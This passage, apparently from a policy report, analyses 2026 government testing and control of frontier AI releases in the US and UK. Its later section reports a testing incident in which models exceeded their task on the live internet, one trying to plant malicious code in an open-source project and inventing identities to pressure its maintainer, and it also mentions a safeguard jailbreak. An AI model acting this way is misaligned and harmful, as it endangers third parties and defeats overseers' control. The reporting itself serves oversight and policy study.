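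A week later Politico reported that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. Reuters repeated the report in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not confirm it. President Trump had told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a months-long dispute over military uses of the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). CAISI therefore seems to have been examining a model that the rest of the government was under orders not to use. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the White House was soon discussing government use of the model with Anthropic.

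By 21 April, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview but CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official told Defense One (2026) that CISA got full access only around the beginning of June, and that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had still not set clear rules for using it by then.

CAISI does not seem to have widely shared any findings it had. "Nobody briefed us" on Mythos, one source complained in another Defense One article (2026) about federal technology chiefs' frustration. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic held sessions on the model for agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in the middle of the month. CAISI may have briefed others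 in secret, but all the known briefings came from Anthropic.

CAISI was still publishing in this period, and on 1 May it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. A practical reason for the different treatment is that anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them without an agreement, while a developer that lends out an unreleased model can ask for confidentiality. But the British institute worked under the same constraint, and Anthropic evidently did not prevent it from publishing.

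### The announcement of 5 May

Four days after the DeepSeek report, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brought the total to five leading American developers. CAISI also said, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the renegotiated partnerships were those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government therefore had an up-to-date testing agreement with Anthropic even though it had told its own agencies to stop using the company's products.

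The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, and joint research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading models that were still unreleased. It did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before a release or how thorough they were. Mythos Preview would fit the description of an unreleased leading model, but NIST does not name any of the models.

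According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, a word that leaves open whether they have to. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking methods. They could not safely do this on a company's ordinary servers.

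The full texts are not public. The table compares what NIST announced in August 2024 with what it announced in May 2026.

| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Whether all five have the same terms |
| Access before release | To major new models | Evaluation before models are publicly available | Which models, how early and for how long |
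| Subjects | A range of risk areas | National security capabilities and risks | Whether loss of control counts |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Not mentioned | Developers frequently provide them | Whether a developer may refuse |
| Other agencies | Not mentioned | May take part in evaluations | Which agencies see which results |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported | What the developer learns of the results |
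| Changes to the model | Institute planned to suggest safety improvements | "Voluntary product improvements" | How often developers make them |
| British institute | Planned to collaborate on feedback | Not mentioned | Whether its staff may see models or results |
| Duty to wait for results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Whether any agreement contains one |

Some of these differences may only reflect changes in what NIST chose to disclose. Anthropic had already given the institute a reduced-safeguard version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the Biden administration had asked the institute that October to work with the NSA on classified tests. The purpose changed more clearly, from safety research with a British partner in the 2024 announcement to national security and the state of international AI competition in the 2026 one.

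The text no longer mentioned Britain, which removed the only announced plan for British involvement in the agreements. Neither government has said that the renegotiated agreements preserve a British role. The omission does not show that CAISI had stopped cooperating with AISI, and the two institutes assessed a Chinese model together that July.

The British institute could still go directly to the companies. Microsoft announced its American agreement together with a British one in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It planned to develop better adversarial testing methods with CAISI, including shared datasets and procedures. Its work with AISI would cover dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI behaves with users "in sensitive contexts". The last is a societal subject, of a kind missing from CAISI's instructions.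 Of the five developers, only xAI seems to have announced no agreement with the British government.

Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Visitors first got an error message and later landed on CAISI's page, and the department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, but it left outsiders with even less information about them.

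### Who could use each institute's finding

The British result was most useful to people who could not test Mythos Preview themselves. AI companies have often been accused of using warnings about their own products as advertising, and Anthropic was accused of this again in April. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explained to its business readers that AISI was well placed to check such warnings, because it had given models the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones. The security company Airbus Protect (2026) used the evaluation in its advice to security teams. Banks also had reason to read it, but none seems to have said publicly that it changed a decision because of the test.

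Foreign governments had fewer alternatives. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was refusing to give China, and apparently the EU, access to the model. AISI's blog posts were among the few sources on the model available to European officials that did not come from the company or its partners. AISI also agreed that month, according to its own announcement, to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

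AISI could not control how others described its published findings. Airbus Protect wrote that AISI had tested Mythos against "real-world cyber capabilities", although AISI had stressed how its ranges differed from real networks. MLex's headline, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, called the institute a regulator, which ministers had expressly told Parliament it would not be. The mistake is a small sign of how the institute might gain de facto authority if enough readers come to treat an adviser as a regulator.

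The release decisions show how far the institute was from that position. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. AISI's figures partly support them, as GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones three times in ten. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview for selected partners. The companies may have had good reasons to choose differently, such as stronger safeguards on one model, but AISI's score did not determine their decisions.

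Publication alone does not prove that AISI was independent of the developer. The April result confirmed Anthropic's claims about its new model and helped the company answer its critics. The sabotage study is better evidence of independence, because AISI published it even though it contained an unflattering result about the same model. But the institute can only publish findings on models that developers agree to show it. This dependence became a serious problem in September, when the White House asked two developers to hold new models back from the British.

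A private American finding can include a working attack or classified information that nobody should publish. It also goes to a government that can cancel contracts, restrict exports or tell its agencies to drop a supplier, so a developer has more to lose by ignoring it than by ignoring a British blog post. But there is no public evidence that any CAISI finding had led to such pressure by the end of May. The government had put pressure on Anthropic, but over military uses of AI, and it started before the company announced Mythos Preview. CAISI may have persuaded Anthropic to change a safeguard or drop a partner, but neither has said so publicly.

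Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in May, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, that the administration was also split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. One person described the struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides as a "knife fight". In early June, after the president signed Executive Order 14409, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results within the government.

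Members of both parties objected to that instruction. Senator Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter to two White House officials that CAISI's published work helped researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the administration to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's joint assessment with AISI still came out in July, so the pause was not complete. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI could not publish its reports and why the page about its agreements had disappeared.

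## The June 2026 export directive, the executive order and the classified threshold

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of frontier models in three ways. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities and a related classified threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from all its customers. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model to a small group of customers at the White House's request. Critics saw a licensing system emerging, although by its terms the order does not create one.

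### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the tests. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Department of War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. The three departments must consult the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

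These agencies had to develop a classified process for assessing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure or example. It is also limited to hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help somebody make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting ONCD, the science adviser and CISA. There is some doubt about what the director determines, because the order says only "such a determination" and the only one mentioned earlier is the choice of threshold. Under a later clause, "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets the designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as responsible for both decisions.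 The drafters probably meant this, since the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

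The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave its partners the model six weeks before the public launch, the government could have it more than ten weeks before the launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered five days would comply with the text. The order does not require officials to finish testing in that time, or the developer to wait if they haven't.

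The order also does not specify whether a foreign government's testers can qualify as trusted partners. If they can, a developer that followed the order might show a model to American officials a month before showing it to the British institute. That would be close to what the White House requested in September.

The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials have relied heavily on this clause, but it only prevents agencies from using Section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement. It does not stop them from using other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves departments' existing powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt pressured into "voluntary" testing could not sue on the order itself.

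### The abandoned draft and the role of Commerce

According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The draft that the administration abandoned in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, though some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

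A 90-day review would have been a heavy burden, since Anthropic released its next models on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Thirty days still allows time for the automated tests and manual follow-up that the British institute has described, and perhaps for full red teaming. Fourteen days would have left time for little beyond the automated tests and their write-up.

The other change added the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials the lead agencies must consult. CAISI is part of NIST, so the change gave it a way to influence the design of the tests. But the order does not mention CAISI, and it omits Commerce from the officials the NSA director must consult when determining whether a model is covered. CAISI, which holds the testing agreements, including those announced in May, therefore has no guaranteed say in that decision.

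CAISI kept testing despite the June pause on its public reports, and its tests mattered in the following weeks, when officials were deciding what to do about models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work.

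At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

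The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting method that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It did not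 object to government power over releases, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose if the models came off the market. Its researchers are therefore less likely to have exaggerated, but officials may still have misread their report.

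Anthropic and the officials seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, which people could get elsewhere. Officials may have worried more about the underlying model, since Fable 5 shared its abilities with Mythos 5 and one way past the filters might lead to others. Both questions are reasonable, but if a single jailbreak is enough to fail a model, no developer can pass, because, as Anthropic pointed out, probably nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

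Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind in June, so they had no shared standard for when to act.

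Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on testing. Anthropic cited this work in its defence on the day of the directive, but it didn't help. Neither government has described any consultation with the British testers before Commerce acted.

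It is also unclear which American finding Commerce relied on. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have found the particular technique worrying but still judged the safeguards strong overall. Since it published neither view, outsiders cannot tell whether the commerce secretary followed his evaluators or overrode them.

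### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter requires neither the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule nor the formal sign-off of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

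Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by people and bodies in a specified group of countries, including Russia and China. Commerce applied it to foreign nationals from every country, without explaining which military-intelligence uses it meant. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

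Either way, Commerce could require a licence only for an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply never sees the weights, the design or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The essay concludes that calling chatbot use a release would be a considerable stretch.

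Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. This is difficult but possible, and the rule on deemed exports still excludes that version.

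Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and thought it had at least a plausible legal framework. He suggested that some of a model's outputs might be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build software for cyberattacks. But he was writing the day before the letter became public, and Commerce had restricted the models themselves, not particular outputs. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

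On balance, the directive looks legally weak, at least as it applied to ordinary users. The company Legion Legaltech challenged it in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Anthropic complied from the first evening and negotiated.

### The terms on which Commerce lifted the controls

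The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Lutnick wrote on X, as quoted by Fortune (2026), that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader aim than fixing a gap in a filter.

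Although Anthropic considered the original finding minor, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. As a result, Fable 5 now turns away harmless coding requests more often.

It also announced four commitments to the US government:

- to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
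- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publication
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- to help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. But it published them in the same post that announced the lifting, after more than two weeks without its best product, so the two are probably related. The wider early access is for American officials. Anthropic did not promise the British institute the same in that post, but it did not withdraw any access either.

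Mythos 5 stayed under closer supervision. By July, Anthropic had restored access for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, in the US and abroad, could use it. In April, Anthropic had itself chosen the users of Mythos Preview, the model's predecessor.

### OpenAI's staggered release

While Anthropic was negotiating, ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was limiting the release because of the request, and that complying was the best way to make the model widely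 available as soon as possible.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners were to have access at first, and that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) includes a milder description from OpenAI, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. The difference matters less if OpenAI would have refused any customer whom officials opposed.

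OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. It also reported that Sol, the most capable model in the series, did not cross the critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that it thought no set of tests could capture every way people might use the model.

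CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the models would launch publicly that Thursday, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

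| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export control letter | A request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | ONCD and the White House science office |
| The developer's position | The finding was minor and did not justify a recall | The model was below its critical cyber threshold |
| What the developer did | Withdrew both models, then added a filter | Began with about 20 partners |
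| CAISI's known part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model before the wide release |
| Delay to general access | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days |

Neither case involved applying the order's threshold, which the agencies had until 1 August to set. OpenAI described its preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

### The framework of August 2026

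On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. That would exclude other companies, researchers and allied governments.

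In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) reports from attendees' accounts that more than ten companies met ONCD, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so "complete" may have been an overstatement. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work together.

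The framework applies only to closed models, which people can use but not download. Officials told the companies that the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. Excluding open models is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall one once others have copies. The threshold also leaves out a part of the industry in which Meta and Nvidia have a large interest.

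On 10 September, more than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The government has also declined to hand over key documents in Protect Democracy's lawsuit to obtain it.

Parts of it could reasonably be kept secret, because test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, and a detailed threshold might show an enemy which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons don't explain why the White House withheld the participants' names or the order of the steps. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria the evaluators would use or who the trusted partners were. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked for the criteria and the basis of the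 restrictions on Anthropic.

### Whether voluntary testing became binding

The argument that it did is that the government sets an unpublished threshold, decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, and can hurt an uncooperative developer through export controls and government contracts. A developer that understands this will submit its models and wait for an answer, whatever the order calls the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the scheme as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that it amounted to "soft compliance", because a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided that its model was a security risk.

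The threshold is classified, but the secrecy may affect the public more than the companies. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a participant may learn how its model scored. A company that never sees the threshold would still find it hard to dispute a finding, or to show that a rival with a similar model got easier treatment. But a secret threshold does not compel anyone by itself. The government restricted three models in June without one, which suggests that its power over releases did not depend on the new tests.

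The government judges its own test, but the order gives it no way to force a developer to hand over a model before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, or if the criteria are too narrow. On paper, then, a developer can avoid an NSA finding by never asking for one. Officials can still scrutinize the model after launch, when they can use it like anyone else, and, as Anthropic found, they can act within days.

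Kessler supplied the best evidence of the government's leverage over developers, which is the most important part of the argument. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. His answer reads as a warning, and it directly connects the voluntary scheme to a compulsory power that his own bureau would use. The White House has said that releases rest entirely with the companies. That is correct about the order, but Kessler's answer better describes the choice they face.

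The government keeps much of this leverage despite doubts about the directive's legality. A developer might well win in court, but only after its best model had been off the market for weeks or months while competitors' models stayed available. The government also takes some risk, because a defeat would deprive it of the tool, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

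Contracts also give the government leverage over developers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Just Security reports speculation that the export directive singled it out for the same reason. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a divided appeals court had upheld the designation in September. Other developers have therefore seen that they can lose government business over a dispute with one department, and that the courts may not reverse the department's decision.

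TechTarget considers it an open question whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. No agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract because a developer refused a test under the order. The threat of losing contracts is therefore more speculative than the export threat, which Kessler made openly.

Anthropic withdrew its models to obey a legal order, so the withdrawal is not evidence about voluntary testing. Its new filter is stronger evidence that evaluators' findings carry authority and are more than advice, because the company changed a product in response to a finding it thought was wrong. However, Anthropic was trying to end a ban at the time and had little choice.

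OpenAI complied with a request that had no legal force. It held back the general release until CAISI had finished more tests, even though it disliked the process and thought the model was below OpenAI's own critical threshold. If the administration had asked for this in 2024, OpenAI could probably have declined with few consequences. But two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, it had seen what might happen if it refused. Altman said cooperation was the quickest way to a wide release, which only makes sense if he thought the government could slow the release down.

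Developers may also come to treat the 30 days as an ordinary part of a launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review. Allowing for it would be a step towards de facto jurisdiction. The law firm's advice suggests that cautious clients might do this, but it isn't evidence that any have.

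Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. Ball's description fits the evidence better, because a licensing regime usually has an application, a standard and a decision that the applicant can appeal. In June the government instead relied on phone calls, a list of customers and its ability to send a letter.

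The formal position has not changed since then. On 30 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the commitment as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

The argument is right that a large American developer can no longer safely refuse to let the government examine a powerful model, or ignore a request to delay one. It goes too far if it means that the NSA's finding now determines whether a model is released. No designation of a covered frontier model seems to be public, let alone one that a developer disputed but obeyed. The commerce secretary and two White House offices made the June decisions, and in Anthropic's case a private company's report prompted the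 government to act. The US government has shown that it can control a release, but not that it follows its test results when it does so.

### Separating the standard from the assessment

If the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. In October the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, proposed dividing the work. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

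The centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The proposal's structure is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

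The group also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Currently, a hospital or power company that wants early access to a model cannot know what it needs to qualify. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for officials to favour particular firms, without revealing anything about the classified tests. It would also give Commerce a defined job in a scheme that otherwise only requires others to consult it.

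The proposal would do more to catch technical errors than to limit the government's power. The centres are independent of the developers, but the Defense Department pays them, and the NSA is part of that department. Even if an assessor told the director that a model was below the threshold, the government might still restrict it by letter, as Commerce did with Fable 5. The extra step would also take time, which the group acknowledges but considers manageable. There are at most 30 days before a model goes to its first partners, and each day an assessor spends checking the NSA's work leaves one less day for testing the model.

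## The dispute over British access, August to December 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released a leading model without first letting the British institute test it. Later that month, news organisations reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American tests were complete. A British newspaper reported that the White House had reversed its position by mid-October. Neither government seems to have published the request, the reversal or the terms for continuing British testing.

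### The August testing incident

On 4 August AISI disclosed that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model went beyond its task and took action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

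AISI had given the models internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. Both steps were normal practice at the time. Staff had not told the models to leave outside systems alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem that there was no legitimate way to finish the task. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

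AISI accepted part of the blame. It wrote that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the evaluation live. It promised to fix both problems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. That ratio is a poor guide to how often the model would overstep on its own, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

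Other testers had similar accidents that summer. On the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into a real website during a test by the private company Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in evaluations built by an outside partner, where a mistake had left the internet connected. In the British case, the testers had opened the connection on purpose.

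### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released its next model on 1 September in two versions, described in its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 was for general use. Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards on biology and hacking, and was available only to vetted users. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement, quoted by Stan, that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

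The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute Mythos 5.1 to test before the release, although comparable American organisations had received it. METR, an American nonprofit, had tested how far the model could speed up AI research. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is too strong, because Politico had reported in 2024 that Anthropic released Claude 3, then a leading model, without a British test. Mythos 5.1 may well have been the first such case since access improved in the summer of 2024, but outsiders cannot check because the British government does not publish a list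 of the models it tests.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested the model before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI confirmed the test on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Its staff had switched off the model's hacking filters, as in July, but this time another language model simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not reach the internet.

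AISI found that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI released Astra, but it is not clear whether the company had these results before the launch, so the release does not show that it disregarded them.

### The request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the request. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

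*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to three models that the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on sale, British testers can use it like any other customer. A request of this kind would therefore mainly prevent them from testing a model before its release, when the developer can still change it before the public gets it.

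On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Reuters, in an account of the story carried by the Straits Times, said representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

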